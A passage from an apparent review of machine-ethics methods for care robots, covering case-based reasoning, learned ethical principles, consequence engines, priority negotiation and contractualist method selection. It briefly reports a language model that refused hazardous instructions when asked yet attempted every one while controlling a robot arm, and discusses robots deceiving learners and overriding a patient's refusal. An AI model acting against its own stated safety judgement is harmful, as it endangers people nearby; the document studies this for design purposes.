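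A more detailed case matches fewer situations, but it is better at separating right from wrong among those it does match. Kuipers illustrates this trade-off with the story of Cain and Abel. A witness's full memory of one brother killing the other would match almost nothing else, the Bible story matches more situations, and the bare rule "thou shalt not kill" matches the most.

### Cases made from people's answers

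A new robot has no experience, so people have to supply its first cases. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019), by researchers at Georgia Tech and Penn State, proposes getting them from surveys. The researchers planned to describe situations the robot might face, ask people what it would be right to do, and store their answers. This was meant to let the robot draw on several ethical theories without anyone having to program a theory such as Kant's.

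The first surveys covered two situations. In one, someone teaches an older adult to sort pills into a container, and could praise bad work to keep a frustrated learner going. In the other, an adult plays a board game with a child, and could lose on purpose or let the child cheat. Both raise the question of when it is acceptable to deceive a person for that person's own good.

In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues report that 100 lay people recruited online answered questions in January 2020. The next month, 22 of 30 invited ethics experts gave usable answers. The lay people made their own ethical choices, while the experts worked out what a person would do under each of five approaches: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics. *Informing a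 Robot Ethics Architecture through Folk and Expert Morality* makes clear that the experts were applying these approaches, so their answers do not show what they themselves thought right.

According to *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022), lay people were reluctant to deceive a learner who was making serious mistakes with the pills. Experts were also reluctant under every approach except social justice theory. This broad agreement is encouraging for a designer who does not want to choose between theories.

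These surveys were about what a person should do. *From HHI to HRI* (Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues, 2023) called it "largely an open question" whether the answers carry over to a robot. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues) describes three more online surveys of American adults, which the team ran in early 2023 to test this. In the first, 86 people read about a human deceiver. In the second, 82 read about a robot, and in the third, 78 also watched videos of one. Respondents gave yes-or-no answers for several versions of each situation, rated their confidence and explained their reasons. The researchers added a swimming lesson in which the teacher falsely promises to catch a child, and a version of the game with a 70-year-old.

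| Share of answers | Human deceiver | Robot, text only | Robot, with video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed deceiving an older adult about pill-sorting | 76% | 86% | 77% |
| Accepted deceiving a child in the game | 71% | 51% | 51% |

Respondents who opposed deception over the pills most often said mistakes could injure or kill. Those who would let the child win mentioned fun and confidence, while opponents worried the child would never learn to play or lose. Melo Cruz and colleagues conclude that people judge deception by a robot much as they judge deception by a human. This conclusion fits poorly with the twenty-point gap in the child's game, although different people answered each survey.

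### From answers to actions

Chen and colleagues used the first surveys to design a Nao robot that watches an older adult practise sorting pills. The robot describes the situation by two yes-or-no features: whether the learner is performing acceptably and whether she is calm. A designer chooses an ethical approach in advance, and the robot looks up the nearest case under that approach. The case gives the probabilities of telling the truth and of deceiving, which come from the survey answers. The robot picks between the two at random with those probabilities, then makes a suitable gesture. In the published example, a calm learner who has been performing acceptably makes a mistake. The robot, using the utilitarian cases, responds with a happy movement as if she had got it right.

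Retrieval is fast because two yes-or-no features allow only four situations. The random choice is harder to defend. It reflects disagreement among people, but a single learner experiences it as inconsistency. In the later text survey about a robot, 14 per cent of answers accepted deception over the pills. A robot that deceived with that probability after each mistake would have about a 78 per cent chance (1 − 0.86¹⁰) of giving false praise at least once in ten mistakes. Most learners who made ten mistakes would therefore receive praise that most respondents opposed. The robot could avoid this by following the majority.

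The two features may also be the wrong ones. Melo Cruz and colleagues could not firmly conclude whether the learner's emotional state or performance affects people's judgements, and hardly anyone mentioned emotion when explaining an answer about the pills. Risk and age seemed to matter more, although the evidence on age comes partly from comparing pill-sorting with a swimming lesson, which differ in other ways. Risk varies little within a single training exercise, which is a reason to leave it out, but it would vary a great deal if the same robot helped with both vitamins and heart medicine. Chen and colleagues point out that designers can add features and cases. They planned trials with people, but their paper doesn't report any.

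### A principle learned from ethicists

Susan and Michael Anderson also start from cases, but their robot does not search through them. Their program GenEth uses cases to infer a general principle, which the robot then applies. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, work through a patient's refusal to take medicine, where the robot can either notify an overseer or not. Each action gets a positive score for a duty it satisfies and a negative score for one it violates. When the refusal is harmful, notifying scores 1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy. Not notifying scores −1 and 1. If ethicists agree that notifying is right, GenEth subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one:

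(1, −1) − (−1, 1) = (2, −2)

The ethicists have in effect judged that two degrees of harm prevention outweigh two degrees of autonomy. From a set of such judgements, GenEth infers a principle that agrees with all of them and is general enough to cover other cases. Let ΔH, ΔB and ΔA be the differences between notifying and not notifying in preventing harm, providing benefit and respecting autonomy. The principle for medication reminders is to notify if

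ΔH ≥ 1, or ΔB ≥ 3, or (ΔH ≥ −1 and ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1).

Suppose that at 8:05 notifying the nurse would prevent no harm, preserve one degree of benefit and reduce autonomy by two degrees. None of the three conditions holds, so SAM does not notify her. If the missed dose is about to harm Patty by 8:30, ΔH reaches 1 and SAM notifies the nurse, no matter how firmly Patty objects. The Andersons explain in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* that a physician enters the greatest possible harm and benefit in advance, and how long each takes to develop or disappear. The robot updates its scores as time passes, so the time budget is part of the calculation.

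The principle is short enough for a nurse to read and dispute. She might ask what counts as one degree of harm, because a single degree overrides any refusal. She might also notice that the principle leaves out fear and trust. SAM can use it to decide when to call her, but not how to speak to Patty until she arrives. SAM learns while its designers build the software, so unlike Kuipers's robot, it will repeat a mistake until someone retrains it. The advantage is that it can't teach itself harmful behavior while unsupervised.

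*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) extended the method to a simulated and a real robot with more tasks. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes the simulated robot, a Nao, which repeatedly chooses among six actions, including charging itself, reminding a patient about medicine and notifying an overseer. The robot scores the actions on features such as keeping commitments, staying ready for work, preventing harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and keeping people from becoming immobile. It then compares the actions in pairs using the learned principle and performs one that ranks highest. Six actions make only fifteen pairs, so the ranking itself takes almost no time.

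Anderson and Anderson imagine a day with a robot of this kind. A resident who is busy talking says he will take his medicine later, and the robot accepts this because little is at stake yet. By the second reminder, a doctor has warned that the resident will soon be in great pain without it. The robot explains this, gets no answer and fetches a nurse. Between the two reminders, the robot also brings someone a book. The ranking therefore also leads it to offer help, whereas a system that only vetoes bad actions would leave it idle.

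Much of the difficulty lies in the scores. Dennis and Fisher note that demonstrations of ethical reasoning tend to use a very simple assessment of the situation or one supplied in advance. They also find it odd that one list of features includes both "readiness", which depends mostly on battery charge, and something as abstract as "good".

The Andersons would let machines decide only where ethicists agree, and they expect agreement to be common in the narrow settings where such robots work. They propose checking a principle by comparing the robot's choices with an ethicist's in the same dilemmas. This is a sensible test of whether GenEth has learned what ethicists think, but it can't reveal a mistake that the ethicists share.

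### New situations

Learning from cases is useful only if the responses also work in situations the stored cases don't cover. Kuipers expects coverage to improve as cases accumulate, provided their verdicts are correct. He would also have robots learn from near misses, such as when a self-driving car could have avoided a dilemma by slowing down earlier. For SAM, the lesson might be to mention the pills before Patty becomes anxious. This idea is attractive because many conflicts are best handled by acting before they start.

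Stored cases have an advantage over written rules because a robot can measure how far a new situation is from the nearest case. The rule-enforcement software for the rehabilitation robot could not distinguish an unforeseen situation from an acceptable one. A designer could have SAM call a person whenever the distance exceeds 5. SAM would then have called someone about Patty when it recorded all three features, because the nearest case was 6.4 away. But the distance covers only the features that SAM records. When SAM did not record confusion, the nearest case was 2.2 away, so it would not have called anyone.

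Robots can also learn by trial and error, receiving rewards for good behaviour. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which this method could lead robots to behave inappropriately in environments they had not met during training. The Andersons call their principle's answers to untested cases provisional, and that word seems to fit all these methods.

The range of cases may matter as much as their number. A robot that has learned from a thousand cases of people refusing pills might still know little about what to do when someone refuses a bath. Kuipers would have the robot group similar cases and work out which features the good results depended on, which gives it a simpler rule that applies to more situations. But if every case in the group involves pills, the robot can't tell whether the good results depended on that feature.

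Explanations could help here. Kuipers wants robots to justify their decisions to people, who can then correct them. If a nurse tells SAM that it should have accepted a refusal because the patient understood what she was refusing, that reason applies to refusing a bath as well as a pill. But SAM could use the reason only if it recorded whether a person understands what they are refusing.

A designer might also let the robot consult a language model when a situation resembles none of its cases. Rogers, Webber and colleagues found in *What Should a Robot Do?* that language models agreed with people about robot deception when the risk was high, but these were judgements about described situations. A robot has to recognise a conflict from what it sees and hears, and respond in time. The model that refused every hazardous instruction when asked, then attempted all of them with a robot arm, shows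 that good judgement in words guarantees little about physical action.

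## Working out the consequences on the spot

Written rules and stored cases only help if someone has prepared for something like the present situation. A robot that can predict where each of its possible next actions would lead needs less preparation, because it can compare the results even when no rule applies and no stored case is similar.

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, has done the most to develop this view. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) starts with someone who sees a stranger about to walk into a hole in the pavement. Most people would intervene, both because they are good and because they can foresee the fall.

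A robot needs foresight because it sometimes has to act without being asked. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, argue that a robot must do more than veto its own harmful actions, because its inaction can also harm people. Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, suggests that robots may be unable to be safe and ethical unless they can simulate themselves and their surroundings. That seems too strong. The rehabilitation robot with nine SLEEC rules alerts a nurse to low blood sugar without simulating anything, because the people who wrote its rules foresaw the danger. Simulation is most useful for dangers that nobody has foreseen.

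A computer can simulate ten seconds of movement in a small fraction of a second. This counters the objection that weighing consequences is slow, as Kuipers said of medical decision analysis.

### The consequence engine

Engineers routinely test a robot's program in a simulator before they run it on the real machine. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a robot a simulator, which they call a consequence engine, to use while it was moving. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary control program, which can also work without it.

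The engine first copies the current positions and directions of the robot and anyone nearby into the simulation. It then simulates one possible action and scores the outcome for the robot and for the person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). After doing the same for each remaining action, it passes the results to the control program, which chooses an action.

Suppose a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four possible actions:

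| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the person at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls into the hole |

If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here her danger scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole, whereas a robot that only avoided collisions would have let her fall.

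The robot's choice depends on the danger score of 4 for a collision. The engine can predict a collision, but people have to decide how bad it would be. A 4 may be fair for a healthy adult and a small robot, but a frail person could break a hip. If the designers scored a collision with her at 10, all four actions would be rated equally dangerous for her, and the robot would choose the one safest for itself.

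The engine's simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate about 300 seconds. Winfield and colleagues looked 10 seconds ahead for each action, which let the robot test 30 actions every half second. Looking 20 seconds ahead would have left time for only 15. In the experiments, the 30 actions were moves to points on a grid around the hole and the robot's destination. The robot chose among them by a weighted score instead of the simple rule. The score favoured moves towards the destination and, if the simulation showed someone in danger, favoured moves towards that person even more strongly.

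Half a second is quick enough to answer Patty when she says she is frightened, and a nurse would probably consider fewer than thirty options. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) cite research suggesting that people evaluate only two or three strategies at a time. They therefore limited a later robot to five options to keep it responsive.

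However, the 2014 robot relied on overhead cameras to track everything that moved, a laptop to run the simulator, and the researchers to tell it where the hole was. Everything also moved slowly. The robot standing in for the person travelled about 7 centimetres a second, or 3.5 centimetres in the half second between rounds of predictions. An adult walking at a normal pace covers about 70 centimetres in that time.

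### One person in danger, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena with a virtual hole in it. On its own, the robot with the engine always avoided the hole on the way to its destination. They then added a second robot as a proxy for a human. The proxy could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, and it drove straight towards the hole. When the engine predicted the fall, the ethical robot left its route and drove into the proxy's path. The proxy swerved away from the hole, and the ethical robot went on to its destination. The ethical robot rescued the proxy in every run.

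The third experiment had two proxy humans, both heading for the hole from the same distance. The robot rescued at least one of them in about 58 per cent of 33 runs. Winfield gives the counts on his blog as one rescued in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

Gizmodo's *Cool Experiment Puts Asimov's First Law Of Robotics To The Test* quoted *New Scientist*'s report that in 14 of 33 trials the robot wasted so much time "fretting over its decision" that both fell in. The robot finished its calculations every half second and lost the time by driving first one way and then the other, so the quotation is misleading if it suggests that the robot thought for too long.

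Winfield found from the videos that in the failed runs the robot clearly had time to rescue one proxy, but it would start towards one, detect the danger to the other and turn round. It could turn back because the engine started afresh every half second, with no memory of its last choice. The successful runs owed a good deal to luck. The proxies never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first, and the robot was well on its way before the engine detected the other.

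A robot can also fail because no rescue is possible. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the experiment as a program on a five-by-five grid and checked every possible run. In several situations the hole lay between the robot and the person, so the robot could not reach her without falling in. They proved that whenever the robot knew a person was in danger and had a safe path to her, she did not fall in. This is a stronger result than any number of trials could give, but it does little to explain the changes of course, because the robot on the grid could reach any square in a single move and so never had time to turn round halfway.

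### Keeping to a choice

A faster computer would not have fixed this fault. It could have tested more actions or repeated its predictions more often, but more frequent predictions also give the robot more chances to change direction. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes a repeat of the dilemma with humanoid Nao robots, whose engine made a new choice about once a second. In three of five trials, the robot, which Winfield calls "pathologically indecisive", set off towards one proxy and then switched to the other.

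Part of the problem is that the engine simulates each action as if the robot will keep going for ten seconds. The prediction that going left will save the first person may be correct if the robot does keep going, but it is wrong if the robot turns right half a second later.

One answer is to have the robot remember its first decision and stick to it, which Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) call "just as bad" in their slides, *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*. Starting afresh also lets the robot correct its mistakes. The engine assumes a proxy will continue in a straight line, which is never quite true, and the error shrinks as the robot gets closer and predicts again. A robot that ignored new predictions might keep chasing someone who had already turned away from the hole.

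A possible compromise is for the robot to switch only if the other option becomes better than its current one by a set margin. Engineers call this hysteresis, and it stops a thermostat from turning the heating on and off every few seconds. The invented scores below rate the two rescues at four successive checks, where a higher score is better.

| Check | Rescue first person | Rescue second person | Choice with no margin | Choice with a margin of 0.5 |
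|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.9 | First | First |
| 2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | Second | First |
| 3 | 6.1 | 5.9 | First | First |
| 4 | 5.9 | 6.0 | Second | First |

Without a margin, the robot turns three times in two seconds and may reach nobody. With a margin of 0.5, it never turns, because the second rescue is never more than 0.2 better than the first.

The drawback is that the robot will sometimes persist with the worse option. If the fifth check gave 5.8 and 6.2, it would continue towards the first person although the second rescue was now better by 0.4. If the gap were widening slowly, the robot would turn eventually, but perhaps too late to reach anyone. The margin also keeps the robot on a first choice that may have been arbitrary, since in the table it rests on a lead of 0.1. A designer would want a margin larger than the random variation in the scores and smaller than any difference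 that matters morally, but there may be no such number.

Vanderelst and Winfield had in fact already used a margin. Their Nao robot enforced the best option only if it beat the next best by at least 0.2, in a scoring system where a person's safety ran from 0 to 1. According to Winfield, the Nao robot in the two-person trials ran identical code, so it presumably had this margin when it changed course in three trials out of five. The margin may simply have been too small. They calculated safety from a person's predicted final distance to the danger, d in metres, as

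safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Around a quarter of a metre from the danger, this curve is so steep that changing the predicted distance by about 8 centimetres shifts the score by 0.2. Ordinary tracking and prediction errors could plausibly be that large.

The same fault would frustrate people in a conversation. SAM might begin to explain why the timing of the pill matters, stop to listen when Patty's voice shakes, and resume the explanation as soon as she pauses. Each response would be reasonable alone, but after several switches she would conclude that SAM was not listening. With a margin, SAM would hear her out, but if she mentioned chest pain, the scores should still change enough for it to call the nurse at once.

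### Predicting people

The proxy humans were easy to predict because they moved in nearly straight lines at a steady speed. Assuming that people move this way can be a good enough model of them. In an experiment Winfield describes, a robot travelled down a corridor among five other robots and assumed that each would keep going unless something was in its way. It travelled slightly further and needed more computing than a robot that only reacted to obstacles, but none of the others came within its safety distance.

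The prediction is less reliable when the other party is also predicting. Winfield's group sent two robots with consequence engines towards each other. In four of five runs they passed without trouble. In the fifth, both turned into each other's path at the same moment, because each had predicted that the other would go straight on, and they then had to work out how to get past each other. Patty will also respond to what she expects SAM to do. If she expects it to nag her, she may leave the room before it has said anything.

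A physics simulator can't predict a person's fear. Vanderelst and Winfield think that modelling the human may be the hardest part of building such a robot, but they also argue that the model need only be as complex as the robot's job requires. They mention a nursing robot that estimates a person's comfort while lifting her from bed, and shop robots that predict when to approach a customer. SAM might manage without a full theory of Patty's mind if it could estimate how likely she is to take the pill by 8:30, and how upset she will be, after each of five or six things it could say. Those estimates would probably come from records of earlier refusals, so the simulator would start to resemble a store of cases.

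A predicting robot can handle a situation nobody foresaw if it is a new arrangement of things its simulator already contains, such as a person approaching the hole from an unexpected side. It can't predict a kind of harm that the simulator leaves out. The 2014 robot could not have coped even with a change in the hole's position, because the researchers had fixed that position in the simulation beforehand.

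The engine also compares only the actions it is given. The first robot could choose where to drive but could not shout. A later version could call out a warning and, if the person answered, stop treating them as unaware of the danger. Bremner and colleagues add a planner that proposes new protective actions for the simulator to test, which seems necessary if the robot is to do more than choose the best of a few given options.

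Even a robot that predicts harm accurately needs a rule for how much a person's wishes should count. In Vanderelst and Winfield's experiments, the Nao robot obeyed an order to go somewhere dangerous to itself, but disobeyed an order when that was necessary to stop the proxy human from reaching danger. It took orders into account only while the proxy human's predicted safety was above 0.75. Below that, it considered only the proxy human's safety. If SAM treated Patty's refusal in the same way, it would respect her wishes until the predicted harm passed a threshold and then ignore them completely. The designer's choice of threshold would matter at least as much as the accuracy of the simulation. The designer's choice of aims matters too, because the same engine can serve a deceptive or aggressive robot.

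Newer robots may predict outcomes with learned AI models instead of hand-built simulators. The learned models could cover far more situations, but they make mistakes about simple physical tasks. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) compares what such models predict with what happens when the robots act. The differences often coincide with failures, such as a missed grasp or an object put down in the wrong place. A robot could treat a growing difference as a signal to stop, but by then it would already have started acting on the bad prediction.

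Language models can predict some harms that a physics simulator would miss, such as a child eating vitamins as if they were sweets, but the robot's program has to prompt them for the prediction. The model in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* named the harm and the person or animal at risk every time it was asked beforehand. While it was controlling the robot arm, it mentioned the harm in only 3 of 464 steps, and most of the caution it expressed was about the arm's own movements. A consequence engine scores the danger to people in every cycle, whereas the arm's program prompted the model only for the next movement. The proposed remedy is to ask the model, before the first movement, whether it would carry out the instruction. This check would have stopped all 15 hazardous tasks. But the check was tested only on images from the start of each task, so it might miss a child who walks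 in halfway through.

### Whose need comes first

Even a perfect prediction would not settle which of two people a robot should help when it can help only one. Winfield and colleagues could have given their robot a tie-breaking rule, but left it out because they thought the choice should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. In *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026) propose basing such choices on the priorities of the people involved. The stakes are lower in their setting, where a robot is guiding one person in a shopping centre when another interrupts and asks for help.

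Each user has an ethical profile, which rates from 1 to 5 how strongly various kinds of people should get priority. Users also state which conditions currently apply to them, and the robot can infer some of these. In the main example, the robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child with her and urgently needs a bathroom. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask the way to the pharmacy.

| Give precedence to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
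|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

The robot then negotiates with itself on behalf of both users. It makes an offer for one of them (the sender), which consists of that person's request and one of their conditions, and judges it by the other person's ranks (the receiver's). Each later offer for the same person reveals one more condition. The value of an offer is

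U = (receiver's ranks for the conditions the sender has revealed) − (receiver's ranks for all the receiver's own conditions)

If U is above zero, the receiver accepts and the sender gets the robot. If not, and the receiver has more conditions to reveal, the robot makes a counter-offer for the receiver. If the receiver has no more conditions, the negotiation ends without agreement and the robot takes a default action, such as serving whoever came first.

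The person who interrupts makes the first offer, so the robot begins by revealing that Bob is elderly. Alice ranks elderly people at 2, and her own conditions add up to 4 + 3 = 7, so U = 2 − 7 = −5 and she rejects the offer. The robot then makes an offer for Alice. If it reveals the child, Bob's ranks give U = 5 − 4 = 1, so he accepts and the robot continues to the bathroom with Alice.

The result is different if the robot reveals Alice's urgency first. Bob ranks urgency at 3, so U = 3 − 4 = −1. He has nothing more to reveal, so the negotiation ends. Alice still keeps the robot if the default is first come, first served, but only because she was there first.

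Now suppose the robot is guiding Bob and Alice interrupts. If it reveals the child first, Bob accepts and Alice gets the robot. If it reveals the urgency first, U is −1 again. Bob has only one condition, so the published rule, taken literally, ends the negotiation at once and Bob keeps the robot. The order therefore determines who gets help, even though Alice would have won by 8 to 4 on Bob's own ranks if the robot had revealed both of her conditions.

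Reichert and colleagues do not specify the order. Their framework grew out of *RobEthiChor*, a system by Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2026) in which two robots negotiate for their users, for instance over who takes a lift first. Real robots using it reached agreement in more than 73 per cent of scenarios, in 0.67 seconds on average. *RobEthiChor* starts with the condition the sender ranks highest, which for Alice is the child. It also lets a user who has run out of conditions make an empty offer and keep listening, so Alice could add the child in the next round. The empty offer is the more dependable safeguard, because the condition Alice ranks highest may not be the one that impresses Bob.

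Comparing the two full lists once would be simpler, since a single robot already holds both. Reichert and colleagues prefer to reveal conditions gradually because this exposes less personal information and makes the decision easier to explain. The privacy argument is strong when two separate robots negotiate, but much weaker when one program has both lists.

Reichert and colleagues tested the framework in simulation with ten invented users. These formed 45 pairs, and each person in a pair took a turn at interrupting, which gave 90 cases. All 90 outcomes matched the ones the researchers had worked out by hand. Each pair also produced the same winner whoever interrupted, so the problem with the order either did not arise among these users or did not affect the software. These results are good evidence that the program carries out the method correctly, but not that real users would think the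 outcomes fair. The researchers suggest user studies to test that.

A decision took between about 1.0 and 1.6 seconds, apart from a few slower cases, even when each profile ranked a hundred considerations. Loading the data of the person who interrupted took about one second of this, so the negotiation took roughly 0.6 seconds at most. A robot that loaded the data as someone approached could answer almost immediately, which is quick enough for a shopping centre.

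Adding up ranks is quick partly because the users have done the moral thinking in advance and the robot predicts very little. The robot cannot tell from the ranks whether Bob wants cough sweets or medicine he should have taken an hour ago, though a recognised emergency can overrule the negotiation. Addition also lets several lesser claims outweigh a serious one. By Alice's ranks, an elderly, disabled person who dislikes crowds scores 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 and would go ahead of someone with a health condition, who scores 5.

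Users could also exploit the system by giving 5 to their own conditions and 1 to everything else, so that they rarely had to give way. Bob, by contrast, loses the robot because he is generous to people with children. The robot can verify some claims, for example by scanning a boarding pass, but Reichert and colleagues leave determined cheating to future work. Patty, on the other hand, would probably get too little priority. If another care home resident called SAM away while she was refusing her pills, her fear would count only if the profiles had an entry for distress and SAM knew it applied to her.

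## Choosing how much thought each case deserves

Rules, stored cases and simulations each suit some conflicts better than others. If Patty didn't hear the reminder, SAM needs only a rule for repeating it. If she refuses because today's tablets look different from yesterday's, repeating the reminder could be dangerous, and SAM should stop and work out what has changed. A robot could therefore have several methods and begin by judging how unusual and how serious each case is. It would use a quick method for familiar, minor conflicts and a slow one for unusual or serious conflicts.

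### Approximating an agreement

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for AI systems in general. Contractualism, as defined there, judges an action by whether the people it affects would agree to it under ideal conditions. These people would have full information and unlimited time, nobody would deceive or coerce anyone, and each person would expect to be better off with the agreement than without it. "Resource-rational" means making the best use of limited time and computing power.

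Nobody can hold an ideal negotiation about every pill, so the robot has to approximate the result. Levine and colleagues sort the possible approximations by who does the bargaining and what the bargain is about:

| | About this case | About how much each person's welfare counts | About general rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people bargain | Negotiate the case | Agree on weights | Agree on rules |
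| The robot simulates the bargain | Virtual bargaining | Modelling implied valuation | Universalisation |
| The robot uses stored results | Precedents | Stored weights | Stored rules |

In virtual bargaining, the robot simulates what each affected person would ask for and what they would agree on. To model implied valuation, it predicts what Patty would infer about her importance if, say, SAM interrupted a call from her sister to remind her about a vitamin. In universalisation, it simulates everyone following a certain rule. The methods in the bottom row need the least computation because the hard thinking has already been done. SLEEC rules and stored cases would both belong there, so this view treats them as tools for particular situations.

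The robot then needs a way to choose among the methods. Let m be a method, xₘ the arrangement it leads to, Δuᵢ(xₘ) the gain to person i compared with having no agreement, and C(m, xₘ) the cost of using the method. The robot should pick the method with the highest value of

E[Δu₁(xₘ) × Δu₂(xₘ) × … × Δu_N(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)]

In words, it multiplies everyone's gains together, subtracts a penalty for using the method, and averages over whatever is uncertain. The penalty can cover computing, storing a complicated rule and asking people for information. Multiplying the gains is the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, and it favours more equal gains. Gains of 3 and 3 give 9, while gains of 5 and 1 give 5, although both pairs add up to 6.

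Suppose the agreement is between Patty and a nurse, who must make an extra visit if Patty misses her dose. SAM's stored rule is to repeat the reminder every five minutes. If Patty is upset, this does little for her (a gain of 1) but may spare the nurse a visit (a gain of 4). Virtual bargaining would instead lead SAM to leave Patty in peace for a while and then offer to ring the nurse so that they can talk, which is worth 3 to each of them. Using the rule carries a penalty of 0.5, and bargaining carries a penalty of 2.

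| | Stored rule | Virtual bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Patty is upset | 1 × 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 3 × 3 − 2 = 7 |
| Patty merely forgot | 3 × 3 − 0.5 = 8.5 | 3 × 3 − 2 = 7 |

SAM should bargain if Patty is upset and use the rule if she forgot. If it is unsure, it should bargain when the probability q that she is upset is above 0.3. Bargaining adds 5 to the product if she is upset and nothing if she isn't, but it carries an extra penalty of 1.5 either way, so it is worthwhile only when 5q > 1.5.

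The formula's choice of method can depend on the units used to measure gains. If SAM measured the nurse's gains in units ten times larger, her 4 would become 0.4 and her 3 would become 0.3. With Patty upset, the rule would then score 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and bargaining 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so SAM would go back to nagging her. Nash's own solution doesn't have this problem, because a change of units multiplies every product by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, but subtracting a cost can change the order. Two losses also multiply to a positive number, so a designer would have to exclude arrangements that leave anyone worse off, as the definition of an agreement already does. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as one possible formalisation, and leave measuring the cost and accuracy of each method to future work.

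### Four ways of prompting

Levine and colleagues tested whether language models could choose between two of these methods, stored rules and virtual bargaining. They developed their prompts on 130 cases adapted from Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' *When rules are over-ruled*. In one case, a stranger offers Hank $1 million to replace one of his absent neighbour's flowers with a plastic one. In another, the stranger offers him ten cents to pour concrete down the neighbour's drains. The rule against interfering with other people's property forbids both, but the neighbour would presumably accept the plastic flower for a share of the money.

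The main test used 120 easy and 120 hard cases about AI agents. In one hard case, an AI assistant can save a product launch and a $1.2 million bonus pool only by retrieving an old work email from the private archive of a colleague who can't be reached. In one easy case, an assistant could save its boss about 15 minutes by opening a file of confidential genetic data. The researchers labelled the correct answers themselves, based on what would benefit everyone involved, which meant breaking the rule in every hard case and following it in every easy one.

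The researchers gave the cases to DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini, which newer models have since replaced. They measured effort in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, because more tokens take more time and money.

| Prompt | Easy cases | Hard cases | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer yes or no | Nearly perfect | Less accurate | Very few |
| Apply the most obvious rules | Nearly perfect | Inaccurate | Few |
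| Simulate a bargain | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Most |
| Choose between rules and bargaining first | Nearly perfect | Between rules and bargaining | Between rules and bargaining |

The last prompt told the model to bargain only if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. Models given this prompt mostly used rules for the easy cases and bargained more often in the hard ones. The prompt helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most, so today's stronger models may need less such guidance.

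The experiment shows that a model can save effort by sorting cases, but it is weaker evidence that the answers were right. Models given the bargaining prompt had to treat whatever the bargainers would accept as the moral answer and ignore other ideas about rights. The labels are based on the same standard, so a high score mainly shows that the models could apply it. DeepSeek R1 refused to open Chloe's archive under the first two prompts and opened it under the other two. Someone who cares about privacy might think the refusals were correct. Breaking the rule also counts as the right answer in every hard case, so a crude program that checked for large sums of money might do well on them.

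The cases were written stories with explicit stakes, and the models had no deadline. SAM would have to work out the stakes from what it saw and heard while Patty waited for an answer. The formula could include a penalty for delay, but the designer would have to make that penalty jump when the time budget runs out.

Unlike Chloe, who could not be asked, Patty is in the room and has said no. If SAM simulated a perfectly informed Patty who agreed to take the pill, it could use that agreement to justify ignoring the real Patty's refusal. Levine and colleagues' scheme can address this problem because it also includes bargaining with real people. Bargaining usually takes more effort than the other methods, but with one person in the room it may take less than a simulation, because SAM can ask Patty what would make the pill easier to take.

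Many scholars dispute the underlying theory as an account of human morality. *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026) answers 27 commentaries on it, including one called "Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral". A designer who rejects contractualism can still use the idea of choosing a method. Levine and colleagues point out that a utilitarian, for instance, would also need quick approximations, because finding the best outcome for everyone can take extensive simulation.

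### Wilson's design for SAM

Wilson's planned decision system for SAM also combines cheap and expensive methods. It has four parts:

- Prohibitions block actions that the designers have ruled out, such as crying to manipulate Patty.
- Social norms suggest an action that fits the situation.
- Analogy reuses an action that SAM learned in a similar situation.
- Moral expectation simulates the states that an action would lead to and adds up the value of what is true in each.

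The last part adjusts the values with two multipliers. The means multiplier gives more weight to anything that serves as a means to the goal, so hurting Patty to get the pill into her counts for more than hurting her by accident. The empathy multiplier changes the values according to how much empathy the situation calls for.

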